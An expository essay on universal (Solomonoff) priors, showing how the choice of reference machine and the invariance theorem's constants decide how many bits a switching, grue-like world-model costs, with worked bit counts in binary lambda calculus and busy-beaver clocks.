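# Control flow and the choice of reference machine in universal priors over programs

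## What is a universal prior over programs, and what is control flow in a world-model?

A universal prior assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer could work out, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. The prior matters most when several hypotheses fit the data equally well. Suppose a lamp has shown green every time anyone looked. "It is always green" fits this record perfectly, and so does "it is green until next March and blue afterwards". No observation before March favours either one, so any preference for the first must come from the prior. The usual reason for preferring it is that the second hypothesis is more complicated, because it needs a test of the date and a second rule to follow afterwards. How much a universal prior lowers the second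 hypothesis's probability because of that test, if at all, depends on how one measures the length of a program.

### Machines, programs and description length

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, where to move and which state comes next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, if a person can compute something by following a fixed procedure, some Turing machine can compute it too.

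A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. It takes a coded description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, and gives the output that machine would produce. The coded description is a program, and the universal machine serves as the programming language. There are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways to code a description. There are also infinitely many programs for any one task, such as printing "hello world" (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*).

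Work on prediction mostly uses a variant called the monotone machine. It reads its program from a one-way tape and writes its output to another, so it can't change a symbol it has written. This suits prediction because past observations don't change either.

The input to a universal machine must show where the description of the imitated machine ends and that machine's own input begins. A prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, does this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, builds a universal machine with one of the simplest such codes. It lists all monotone machines as $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on, and encodes $T_n$ as $n-1$ ones followed by a zero. The universal machine reads up to the first zero, identifies $T_n$ from the number of ones, and runs it on the rest of the tape. The code for $T_n$ is $n$ bits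 long, so specifying the hundredth machine takes a hundred bits.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses a more compact code. It puts the description's length, in a form that marks its own end, before the description itself. A machine with a 1,000-bit description then has a code of about 1,020 bits. Under the other scheme, if the list runs through all descriptions in order of length, the same machine could be near position $2^{1000}$, and its code would have that many bits. Both constructions are universal, meaning that every computation has a program, but universality doesn't limit how long the program is.

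Once someone has settled on a universal machine $U$ as the reference machine, the description length of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

The prefix Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints it. A thousand nines in a row have a small $K$ because a short loop prints them, while a thousand random digits have a large $K$ because the program has to contain the digits. The same measure applies to hypotheses such as world-models. A world-model here is a rule that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations (for an agent, the probabilities also depend on its actions). *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) defines the description length $K(\nu)$ of such a rule $\nu$ as the length of the shortest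 self-delimiting code for a Turing machine that computes it.

### Two ways of writing the prior

Imagine filling the program tape of the reference machine with coin flips. The chance that the flips begin with one particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. Add up these chances over all the programs whose output begins with $x$, and the result is the universal probability of seeing $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

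The star means that the output may continue after $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would not produce $x$ without their last bit, so that it does not count the same program again with extra bits appended. No minimal program is a prefix of another, so a sequence of coin flips can start with at most one of them, and their probabilities add up to at most one.

Rathmanner and Hutter show how a preference for simplicity follows from equal weights. They start by giving every string of exactly $L$ bits the same probability, $2^{-L}$. A program that needs only $\ell$ of those bits works whatever the remaining $L-\ell$ bits are, so it appears in $2^{L-\ell}$ of the strings. Its total probability is therefore $2^{-\ell}$, which halves with each extra bit of program length.

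The other standard form starts from world-models instead of programs. Each model gets a weight set by its description length, and the prior is the weighted average of what the models predict:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Hutter reports that $M$ and $\xi$ agree up to a constant factor, so for many purposes we can use whichever is more convenient. The sum runs over a slightly wider class than the computable probability distributions. It also includes models whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and models whose probabilities add up to less than one because the sequence may stop. No program can compute either $M$ or $\xi$ exactly.

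The two forms weight individual models differently. In $\xi$, a model's weight depends only on its shortest program, whereas in the coin-flip picture every program that computes the model adds to its weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds its prior on the coin-flip picture and argues that the weights it gives to individual models are not just description lengths expressed another way, even though the average over all models is the same $M$.

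$K(x)$ is the complexity of the data, and $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of a model. Hutter warns against skipping the models and predicting with $2^{-K(x)}$ in place of $M(x)$. The two are roughly equal, but they can differ by a factor whose exponent is on the order of the number of bits needed to describe the length of $x$. Predicting the next symbol often depends on a difference of only a few bits, which an error that large can hide. For the question of branches, the relevant quantity is $K(\nu)$.

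### The running pair, and what one does with the weights

The simplest case of the problem uses two world-models for a sequence of bits, with steps numbered from 0. The plain model P predicts 0 at every step. The switching model S predicts 0 before some step T, the switching time, and 1 from step T on. Let $b = K(S) - K(P)$ be the number of extra bits that S needs on the reference machine. The prior then favours P over S by $2^b$ to 1.

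Before step T, both models predict every 0 with probability 1, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number. The ratio of the weights therefore stays at its prior value, which depends only on $b$. If T is a million and one, even a million zeros leave the ratio unchanged. The bit at step T then rules out one of the two models.

How much $b$ matters depends on how one predicts. A mixture predictor averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) predictor picks the model with the highest posterior probability and predicts as if it were true. Suppose the only models are P and S, and the data up to step T are all zeros. The mixture then gives probability $1/(1+2^b)$ to a 1 coming next, which is about one in a thousand for $b=10$ and one in three for $b=1$. For $b=-10$, on a machine where S happens to have the shorter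 program, it is 99.9%. The MAP prediction depends only on the sign of $b$, and is a certain 0 when $b$ is positive and a certain 1 when $b$ is negative. Changing the reference machine so that $b$ moves from 1 to $-1$ therefore reverses the MAP prediction, while the mixture's probability of a 1 rises from one in three to two in three.

The full set of hypotheses includes a switching model for every value of T. In a mixture, these models' weights add up, so together they may hold a noticeable share even if each weight is tiny. Under MAP, only the model with the highest posterior counts. The computer scientist Michael Cohen relied on this difference in the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). He thought that a group of untrustworthy world-models holding a tenth or even a fiftieth of the posterior might do harm in a mixture, and that MAP would avoid this problem by using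 only the top model. Another participant had already doubted that MAP helps, since some model always happens to compress slightly better than its rivals, and the choice may be close to random. For P and S, this is a serious objection whenever $b$ is small, but a much weaker one when $b$ is large and has the same sign across machines.

### Control flow belongs to a program

Control flow is whatever in a program determines which instruction runs next: its tests, its branches and its loops. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, whose agent design raised the question of whether a prior penalises it, left the term to the reader's intuition. Intuition is fine for telling a program with an "if" from one without. It gets into difficulty when the thing in question is a world-model, as four small programs show, with T set to 10:

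```
A:  repeat: print 0
B:  t = 0; repeat: (if t < 10 print 0, else print 0); t = t + 1
C:  t = 0; repeat: (if t < 10 print 0, else print 1); t = t + 1
D:  print 0000000000; repeat: print 1
```

A and B produce the same output, so both are programs for P. C and D are both programs for S. B and C have the same amount of control flow, while D has no test, only a loop like the one in A. A world-model is a function from histories to probabilities, and a function has no branches, so we can count branches only in a particular program, such as B or C.

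B and C are also the same length, and they differ in one character. But P has another program, A, which is much shorter. If a prior gives S less weight than P, that is because S has no program as short as A. The prior has no separate penalty for "if" statements. In the coin-flip form, B even adds a little to P's share, despite its idle branch.

In the doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, treating simplicity as a property of form and generalisation as a property of function. Description length connects the two by assigning each function the length of the shortest program that computes it, but that number holds only for the reference machine used. We can therefore make the question of whether the prior penalises control flow precise by asking whether $K(S)$ is larger than $K(P)$ on a given reference machine, and by how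 much.

The choice of machine also matters because a test may not be visible in the program. A program for S could print the smaller of 1 and the whole part of t/10, without using an "if". This formula contains a branch if "the smaller of" is a routine with a comparison inside it, but not if it is a built-in operation. At the lowest level, counting branches largely loses its meaning, since every step of a Turing machine depends on the symbol under the head and is therefore a test. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that one can describe an ordinary computer as a Turing machine in two ways. The table of rules can be the hardware, with the whole memory as tape, or it can be the program in memory. Both descriptions are correct. A test can therefore be in the program, where it takes up bits, or in the rules of the reference machine, where it adds nothing to the length of any program.

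Description length also leaves out running time. Cohen's intuition in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* was partly that control flow takes time to evaluate, even in the rare cases where it needs no more code. That is a reason to expect a prior that penalizes computation steps to give control flow less weight. It doesn't support the claim that $K(S)$ exceeds $K(P)$, because $K$ measures only program length.

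### Grue

P and S are a binary version of a philosophical puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. He defined an object as "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so why expect the next one to be green rather than blue? The natural reply is that "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions time, but Goodman answered that this depends on the words one starts with. If "grue" and "bleen" (blue if already observed, otherwise green) are the basic words, then the definition of "green" has to mention time: grue if already observed, otherwise bleen.

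Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, extends the argument to universal priors with an example close to the pair above. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six, with a counter and an extra loop (Neth does not claim that either is the shortest possible). The shorter program favours predicting another zero, but Neth says this holds only relative to a "natural" universal machine. On a "gruesome" one, the sequence that switches is simpler. The machine's built-in operations play the role that basic predicates played for Goodman. Neth concludes that without a principled reason to choose the natural machine, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

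I think it would be too quick to say that the computational version is therefore no improvement on the verbal one.

Two universal machines can each simulate the other, so the invariance theorem puts a fixed limit on how far their description lengths can differ. Goodman's argument gives no such limit for languages in general. But the limit can be large, and a few bits may be enough to break a tie between P and S.

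This leaves three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how many bits a branch takes on a particular machine, which can be answered by writing programs for P and S and counting their bits. The second is how much that number can change when someone swaps the machine for a different universal one. A single count in Python cannot settle this, because a claim about all universal machines needs a proof, and one gruesome machine is enough to refute it. The third is whether some machine is the right one to measure on. Counting bits cannot answer this, because every count already assumes a machine. An answer would need an independent reason to call one machine's list of built-in operations better than another's.

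## When do two description lengths count as approximately equal?

Changing the reference machine changes the lengths of P and S, and may change the gap $b$ between them. Any two universal machines provably give the same description lengths up to a constant. This result compares the lengths of the same hypothesis on two machines, so it doesn't establish whether two hypotheses have similar lengths on the same machine.

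### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U is universal, some string $\alpha$ turns it into a copy of V: given $\alpha$ followed by any program $p$, U does exactly what V does when given $p$ alone. In everyday terms, $\alpha$ is an interpreter for V's language, written in U's language. Its length is the compiler constant $c_{V\to U}$, the number of bits U needs in order to run V's programs. The invariance theorem states that for every object $x$

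$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{V\to U}.$$

To prove it, let $q$ be a shortest program for $x$ on V, with length $K_V(x)$ bits. Then $\alpha q$ is a program for $x$ on U, with length $K_V(x) + c_{V\to U}$ bits, and the shortest program for $x$ on U can't be longer than $\alpha q$. The constant $c_{V\to U}$ is the same for every $x$ because $\alpha$ doesn't depend on $x$. The argument also works when $x$ is a world-model, since U computes from $\alpha q$ whatever V computes from $q$.

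In 1964, Solomonoff called the string $\alpha$ the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) recount in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* Its length depends on how U codes the machines it imitates. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves the theorem with a universal machine that first reads the number of the machine to imitate. As in the more compact code of the previous section, the number follows its length, which is written here as a row of ones with a closing zero. In Bédard's notation the number 1,000 has nine bits, because the leading one is omitted, so the thousandth machine takes 19 bits. The simpler code, which writes the whole number as a row of ones, needs a thousand bits for the same machine.

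V can imitate U as well, at a cost of $c_{U\to V}$ bits, which gives the same inequality with the machines exchanged. Together the two inequalities put a limit on the difference in both directions:

$$-c_{U\to V} \;\le\; K_U(x) - K_V(x) \;\le\; c_{V\to U} \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The two constants need not be close. Suppose U uses Bédard's code, V uses the row of ones, and both machines are near position 1,000 on the same list. U needs about 19 extra bits to run V's programs, while V needs about a thousand to run U's.

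### Lengths, probabilities and logarithms

Two length functions $f$ and $g$ are equal up to an additive constant if there is a number $c$, the same for every object $x$, such that $|f(x)-g(x)| \le c$. The usual notation is $f(x) = g(x) + O(1)$, or $f \overset{+}{=} g$.

For probabilities, approximate equality allows a constant factor instead of an additive constant, because each extra bit of length halves a weight. Two functions are equal up to a multiplicative constant, written $f \overset{\times}{=} g$, if each is at least some fixed positive fraction of the other. A difference of 10 bits corresponds to a factor of 1,024, or about a thousand, so 20 bits correspond to a factor of about a million, 30 bits to about a billion and 40 bits to about a trillion.

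The theorem carries over to priors. If U's program tape is filled by coin flips, the first flips spell out $\alpha$ with probability $2^{-c_{V\to U}}$, and from then on U behaves as V would on a random tape. The universal probability of any data on U is therefore at least $2^{-c_{V\to U}}$ times its universal probability on V. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives the matching result for individual hypotheses: $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)}\rho(x)$ for every world-model $\rho$ in the class that $M$ covers. If $\rho$ has a 30-bit description, then $M$ gives any data at least about a billionth of the probability that $\rho$ gives them. This property, called dominance, makes a prior universal in the technical sense.

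Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the description length $K(x)$ equals, up to an additive constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference machine prints exactly $x$ and halts when its program consists of coin flips. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, writes out the proof for the case where the machine also receives side information. According to *Properties of optimal prefix-free machines as instantaneous codes* (2010), $2^{-K_V(x)}$ is a universal probability for every machine V that satisfies the invariance inequality relative to all other machines.

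Some results hold only up to a logarithmic term, $O(\log n)$, where $n$ is the length of the strings. These results usually concern plain complexity, an older version of description length in which programs don't have to mark their own end. Joining two such programs requires recording where the first stops, which in Bédard's proof takes about twice the logarithm of the first program's length. With self-delimiting programs, the added length is only a constant. Vitányi notes that prefix complexity, which uses self-delimiting programs, exceeds plain complexity by at most a term logarithmic in the length of the string.

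A random string of a million bits has a complexity of about a million bits, so a logarithmic error of 20 or 40 bits hardly matters in a theorem about how complexity grows. But it matters a great deal when comparing P with S, because writing down a switching time T takes about $\log_2 T$ bits if T has no shorter description, which is 20 bits for a T near a million. An equation that ignores logarithmic terms therefore omits the bits that specify when the model switches, and those 20 bits change the prior odds by a factor of about a million.

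### What "up to a constant" leaves out

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) is written as a dialogue. One speaker concludes from the invariance theorem that we can talk of *the* Kolmogorov complexity of a string, and the other jokes that it is then an integer defined up to a constant. The joke has a serious point, because any two individual numbers are equal up to a constant. The relation is only informative for functions on infinitely many objects, where it means that the difference between the functions is bounded.

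Any two finite description lengths differ by a constant, so "P and S have the same description length up to a constant" is true of every pair of hypotheses on every machine. An argument that a universal prior treats two particular models about equally therefore can't rest on that statement. For example, if $K(P)$ is 50 and $K(S)$ is 5,050, the lengths differ by a constant, 5,000, but the prior odds are $2^{5000}$ to 1 in favor of P.

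Saying that two description lengths are approximately equal becomes informative again when the claim covers an infinite family of models, and it may then be false. Let $S_T$ be the switching model that changes its rule at step $T$. For each $T$, the gap between $K(S_T)$ and $K(P)$ is a fixed number. But no single number bounds the gap for all $T$, because there are infinitely many of these models and only finitely many programs below any given length. A claim that a branch adds "only a constant" to the description length should therefore specify what may vary while the constant stays fixed. The claim is correct if only the amount of data seen so far varies, since the gap doesn't depend on the data, but it is false if the switching time varies.

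Bauwens and colleagues call a statement $O(1)$-robust if it stays true when the complexity function changes by a bounded amount. Many theorems of the field are robust in this sense, but the statement "P is simpler than S" is not. Bauwens and colleagues point out that such a comparison would have an objective meaning only if everyone agreed on one programming language, and even then the meaning would be somewhat arbitrary.

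A small change to the reference machine can alter a comparison of description lengths, as a machine in Bienvenu (2021), *Some Questions of Uniformity in Algorithmic Randomness*, shows. It is based on a universal machine U with self-delimiting programs. It runs even-length programs as U does, but odd-length programs need one extra bit at the end, which can be 0 or 1 and has no effect. Odd description lengths therefore increase by one bit, and even ones stay the same. If P has 10 bits and S has 11 on U, the new lengths are 10 and 12, and the odds in favour of P double. If P has 11 and S has 12, both now have 12, so P is no longer preferred. A MAP predictor would have to break the tie in some other way.

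Bienvenu used this machine to separate two definitions of universality. A machine is universal by adjunction if, for every other machine, there is a fixed string $\alpha$ that can be put before any of that machine's programs to get the same output. A machine is (additively) optimal if it satisfies the invariance inequality, which is a weaker condition. This machine is optimal but not universal by adjunction, because it rejects programs of odd length, and putting the same $\alpha$ before all of another machine's programs can produce some of odd length. The distinction doesn't matter for description lengths, because Bauwens and colleagues prove that every optimal machine has exactly the same length function as some machine that is universal by adjunction.

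A more direct way to compare two hypotheses is to name a tolerance. "P and S are within 10 bits of each other on U" can be true or false, and it means that the prior odds between them are no worse than about a thousand to one. But being within a tolerance is not transitive. For example, three models might be 0, 8 and 16 bits longer than the simplest one. With a tolerance of 10 bits, the first is close to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third are 16 bits apart, which gives odds of about 65,000 to 1. So even if adding one branch to any model changes its length by at most 10 bits, adding many branches can change it by much more. If each branch adds 8 bits, a model with fifty branches is 400 bits longer than the one with none.

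Equality up to an additive constant is transitive only because the constant isn't fixed in advance. If $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $c$, and $g$ and $h$ by at most $d$, then $f$ and $h$ differ by at most $c+d$, which is again a constant but may be larger than either $c$ or $d$.

### When a difference survives a change of machine

The invariance theorem does have a consequence for a pair of fixed hypotheses, provided we keep the constants and don't hide them in an $O(1)$. Suppose S is longer than P by D bits on U. On V, S can be shorter than it was on U by at most $c_{V\to U}$ bits, because otherwise U could run V's program for S and have a shorter one itself. P can be longer on V by at most $c_{U\to V}$ bits, because V can always run U's program for P. In symbols,

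$$K_V(S) \;\ge\; K_U(S) - c_{V\to U} \;=\; K_U(P) + D - c_{V\to U} \;\ge\; K_V(P) + D - (c_{V\to U} + c_{U\to V}).$$

The gap on V therefore differs from D by at most the sum of the two compiler constants.

Let D be 40, so that the prior on U favours P by about a trillion to one. If the constants sum to 30, S is still at least 10 bits longer than P on V, so the prior on V still favours P by at least a thousand to one. If the constants sum to 60, the gap on V can be anywhere from −20 to 100 bits. At −20 bits, the prior on V gives S about a million times the weight of P.

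The theorem doesn't determine where V falls within the second range, and a large sum of compiler constants is not evidence of a reversal. If V has no better way to compute either model than to run U's program for it through the interpreter, both lengths rise by the same $c_{U\to V}$ bits, and the gap stays at exactly 40 even if the interpreter is a million bits long. To reverse the order, V needs a program for S that is more than D bits (40 in this example) shorter than the translation of U's program, using a shortcut that it doesn't also have for P. Such a shortcut can save at most the sum of the compiler constants. Some universal machines have shortcuts of this kind by design.

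The bound also extends from two machines to many. If the two compiler constants between each pair of machines in a group sum to less than D, and S is at least D bits longer than P on one of the machines, then S is longer than P on all of them.

### How large the constants are

The answer depends on the size of the constants, and estimates vary widely. Andrei Kolmogorov, who introduced the complexity measure in 1965, doubted that anyone could choose a machine in a non-arbitrary way, but he expected complexities under "reasonable" choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is precise enough for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but not for a prior. Levin objected in 1977 that complexity often appears in the exponent of an important expression, where only a constant of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. The prior's weight $2^{-K}$ has $K$ in the exponent,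 so an error of a hundred bits in $K$ changes the weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

Levin proposed a machine and thought that in one version the constant, compared with other natural measures, would stay within several tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues, who quote him, add that nobody seems to have used this machine since. They also describe John Tromp's work with combinatory logic, a very small programming language. A universal program in it takes only 425 bits, but one of the explicit constants Tromp computed for standard theorems was 1,876 bits. They also draw a rough analogy with programming, where an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes of memory. This suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, though a language designed to be easy to interpret could have much smaller constants.

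With compiler constants of 300 bits in each direction, the invariance theorem guarantees that two machines agree on which description is shorter only when the lengths differ by more than 600 bits. With constants of 30 bits, roughly what Levin hoped for, the threshold is 60 bits. The programmer's estimate would raise it to 20,000 bits or more. The time test in a switching model, not counting the number T, is a short piece of code that may well take fewer than 60 bits in a compact language. If so, even with 30-bit constants the theorem can't guarantee that the test counts against S on both machines.

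All these figures are for machines that someone considers reasonable. Across all universal machines, the constant can be arbitrarily large, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) stresses. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the standard way to produce a large one: take an existing language and add a very short program that stands for a particular long one. Both languages are universal, and the invariance theorem holds between them with a constant large enough to cover the abbreviation. Whether we may exclude such languages by requiring short compilers depends on what makes a machine natural, which the theorem doesn't address.

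### A choice of machine is a choice of encoding

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that description length depends only on which output the reference machine gives for each input. These differences therefore don't come from hardware, such as the number of internal states or tapes, despite the word "machine". Two machines are functionally equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input, and such machines give every object the same complexity. Once a universal machine's input has named a machine to imitate, the imitated machine determines the output. Universal machines can therefore differ functionally only in their encoding scheme, which sets which input names which machine.

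The encoding can greatly change the gap between two description lengths. Suppose that, in a numbered list of all machines, the third computes P and the 500th computes S. For simplicity, we count only the bits that name these two machines and ignore any shorter programs that compute P or S. If the code for a machine is a row of ones with a closing zero, P takes 3 bits and S takes 500, a gap of 497 bits. In Bédard's code, P also takes 3 bits but S takes 17, so the gap is only 14 bits, even though both codes use the same list and can name every machine on it.

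So whether a machine penalises control flow depends on whether rules that switch get longer codewords than rules that don't.

### Turing-complete is not enough

The proof of the invariance theorem assumed that U could accept V's program bit for bit after a preamble of fixed length. A machine may be unable to do this even if it can perform every computation.

Bédard gives the example of a machine W that can imitate every other machine but must be given the program as a number written as a row of ones. A 10-bit program then takes between 1,024 and 2,047 ones, and a 20-bit program takes more than a million. No constant bounds the added length, because it roughly doubles with every further bit. When W imitates a machine this way, two models with programs of 20 and 30 bits on that machine end up about a billion bits apart or more on W. W is universal in Turing's sense, but it isn't additively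 optimal. *Notes on random reals* (2012) likewise warns that the two meanings of "universal" don't apply to the same machines.

The online essay *turing complete vs turing universal* argues that the difference between Turing-completeness and Turing-universality matters for learning. It calls a machine Turing-universal if, for every Turing machine, some sequence of bits makes it imitate that machine exactly from then on. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every computable function, possibly with the inputs and outputs translated. The essay's main example is the lambda calculus, a formalism in which everything, including the bits 0 and 1, is a function. On a universal Turing machine, a few bits of program commit the machine to a hypothesis, and the prior penalizes the hypothesis only for those bits. The essay claims that in the lambda calculus we can build the simulated machine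 but can't force the random input that follows to consist of simulated bits.

The difference is clearest in the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the data. Under a universal prior, the loss exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant, however long the data are. Under a prior based on the lambda calculus, according to the essay, the loss is only guaranteed to be at most some multiple of the rival's. Suppose, for illustration, that a randomly drawn term is a plain 0 or 1 nine times out of ten. Each bit passed to the simulated machine then weakens the guarantee by $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits. The total is about 152 bits after a thousand bits of input and keeps growing with more input.

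Two readers objected in the comments. One proposed giving each lambda term a weight that falls with its length, letting the terms describe whole probability distributions, and mixing their predictions. The other thought the comparison unfair because the ordinary lambda calculus has no programs of infinite length, and suggested that a probabilistic version would be equivalent to monotone machines. The first objection seems right. Hutter notes that a weighted sum of models dominates each of them for any positive weights. This is because the sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms. In such a mixture, each hypothesis is penalized for its description length once, not again with each new observation. The essay's argument therefore counts against one way of feeding random input to the lambda calculus, but not against the lambda calculus as a language for describing hypotheses.

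Everyday programming languages have a mild form of the same problem. A Python program can contain another machine's program, but if it writes each bit as the character 0 or 1, it uses eight bits of source code for every bit it passes on. A gap of 10 bits between two hypotheses then becomes a gap of 80. Packing the bits more tightly, or having the interpreter read the rest of its own file as raw data, reduces the overhead to a constant. Anyone who compares P and S by counting characters of source code needs to know which of these methods the programs use.

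## How many bits does an extra branch cost?

The invariance theorem limits how far the gap $b$ between S and P can shift when the machine changes, but it doesn't give the value of $b$ on any machine. To get a number, someone has to write a program for S and count its bits. The count is only an upper bound on $K(S)$, because a shorter program may exist.

### The parts of a switching model

Let A be the later rule, which S follows from step T on. In the running pair, A is "predict 1 at every step". (The letter has nothing to do with the program labelled A earlier.) On every reference machine,

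$$K(S) \le K(P) + K(A) + K(T) + c.$$

The proof builds a program for S by joining four strings: a wrapper of $c$ bits, then the shortest self-delimiting programs for P, A and T. The wrapper computes T and starts a counter at zero. While the counter is below T, the wrapper outputs P's predictions, and after that it outputs A's. The strings need no separators because each program marks its own end.

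Subtracting $K(P)$ gives $b \le K(A) + K(T) + c$. Only the term $c$ covers the branch itself, meaning the counter, the comparison and the instructions that choose between the two rules. The value of $c$ depends on the machine but is the same for every $P$, $A$ and $T$.

The term $K(A)$ accounts for the bits needed to include the second rule, A, and it is often larger than necessary. For example, "predict the opposite of P" is a short addition to P's program, however long P is. If the wrapper lets the later rule use P's program, the length of A's description given P can replace $K(A)$.

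The bits for T are harder to avoid. From any program for S in the running pair, a short fixed routine can recover T by counting the zeros before the first 1. If that routine has $c'$ bits, then $K(T) \le K(S) + c'$, and the two inequalities together give

$$K(T) - c' \;\le\; K(S) \;\le\; K(T) + K(P) + K(A) + c.$$

With P and A fixed, the length of S equals $K(T)$ up to an additive constant as the switching time varies. S is longer than P when $K(T)$ is large, but when $K(T)$ is small, the constants can outweigh it, and the inequalities don't determine which model is longer.

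### What it takes to write down T

The compact code in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* encodes an arbitrary 20-bit string T in 29 bits, plus a constant for the decoding routine. The first nine bits give the length of T, as four ones, a zero and four more bits, and the other 20 are T itself. Few 20-bit strings have a much shorter description, because there are only 1,023 possible programs of fewer than ten bits, and these can describe at most one 20-bit string in a thousand.

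For $T = 10^{100}$, which has 333 binary digits, the same code would need about 350 bits. But in a language with a power operator, "10**100" is seven characters, or 56 bits. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) gives a more extreme case from bc, a calculator program that works with numbers of any size. The eight characters "9^999999" fit in 64 bits and evaluate to a number with 954,242 digits.

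The number of bits needed to specify a switch therefore depends on how irregular the switching step T is, rather than on how late it comes. A model that switches at step $10^{100}$ can have a shorter program than one that switches at an arbitrary step near $10^{30}$.

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols can take before it halts, starting on a tape of zeros. A switching model can use such a halting machine as a clock, predicting 0 while the machine runs and 1 once it has stopped. The program then contains the machine's table of rules instead of the number T, and T is the machine's running time, which can be as large as BB(n).

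BB(5) is 47,176,870, which researchers proved in 2024. A five-state table takes about 45 bits (the count follows below), whereas the compact code writes that number out in 34, so at five states the clock is a waste of bits. With a sixth state, the table takes about 56 bits. Nobody knows BB(6), but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine, found in June 2025 by a contributor called mxdys, that runs for more than

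$$10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 8$$

steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of exponents, so $10\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $10^{10^{10}}$. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that one is a third tower, eight tens high. The record from 2022 was already too large to write in decimal digits with one digit on every atom in the cosmos, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

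So adding about 12 bits to the clock moves the switch from step 47 million to a time that no observer will ever reach. Tromp describes busy beaver functions as something like an inverse of Kolmogorov complexity, because the largest output of any program of up to $n$ bits is also the largest object with a description that short. These functions eventually outgrow every computable function, so no computable lower bound on $K(T)$ can grow without limit as $T$ increases, however slowly it grows. Some enormous $T$ will always have a shorter description than such a bound allows.

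Such running times are rare among numbers of their size, since there are fewer than $2^{57}$ six-state tables and each gives at most one running time. But a prior over programs gives them more probability than the unremarkable numbers near them.

With such a clock, it can also be hard to tell whether a program switches at all. Some six-state machines are cryptids, the busy beaver researchers' term for machines whose halting depends on a very hard mathematical problem. BusyBeaverWiki reports heuristic arguments that one of them, Antihydra, probably never halts, but nobody has a proof. The program "predict 0 while Antihydra runs, then 1" is a program for P with an idle branch if Antihydra runs forever, and a program for S if it halts. The table has the same number of bits either way.

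### Binary lambda calculus

To count the bits that the branch itself adds, we need a specific machine. John Tromp designed one for this kind of measurement, based on a binary notation for the lambda calculus. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006), he used it to obtain upper bounds with explicit constants in algorithmic information theory.

Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* sets out the notation's three rules. The bits 00 begin a function, 01 applies one term to another, and a variable is a run of ones followed by a zero. The number of ones indicates which enclosing function the variable belongs to, counting outwards from the nearest.

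There is no "if" instruction, because the truth values do the choosing. "True" is the function that takes two arguments and returns the first, and "false" returns the second. In this notation true takes 7 bits and false takes 6. To write "if $b$ then $p$ else $q$", one applies $b$ to $p$ and the result to $q$:

$$01\;\;01\;\;b\;\;p\;\;q$$

That is 4 bits plus the lengths of the three parts. If the condition is already available as a variable, such as the most recent observation, $b$ may take as few as 2 bits. Turning a model that always follows $p$ into one that follows $p$ or $q$ then takes 6 bits plus the length of $q$. The 6 bits lower the weight by a factor of 64, and $q$ itself will take more than 6 bits if the second rule is at all complex.

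In a switching model the condition is about time, and one can avoid testing it. The lambda calculus usually represents the number $n$ as a Church numeral, a function that applies another function $n$ times. A numeral is therefore a ready-made loop. Take the function "put a 0 in front of a sequence", which has 20 bits, and apply it T times to an endless sequence of ones, which has a 34-bit program. The result is T zeros followed by ones forever, which is S. Counting two applications at 2 bits each, the program has

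$$58 + \text{length}(\text{numeral for } T)$$

bits. The same style of program for an endless sequence of zeros, the plain model P, has 35 bits. (It is one bit longer than the program for endless ones because the language represents the bit 0 by "true".) The price of switching then depends on how T is written:

| Switching time T | Bits for T | Bits for S | Gap over P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 114 | 79 |
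| 16 | 30 | 88 | 53 |
| 65,536 | 34 | 92 | 57 |
| $2^{256}$, about $10^{77}$ | 36 | 94 | 59 |
| $10^{100}$ | 84 | 142 | 107 |

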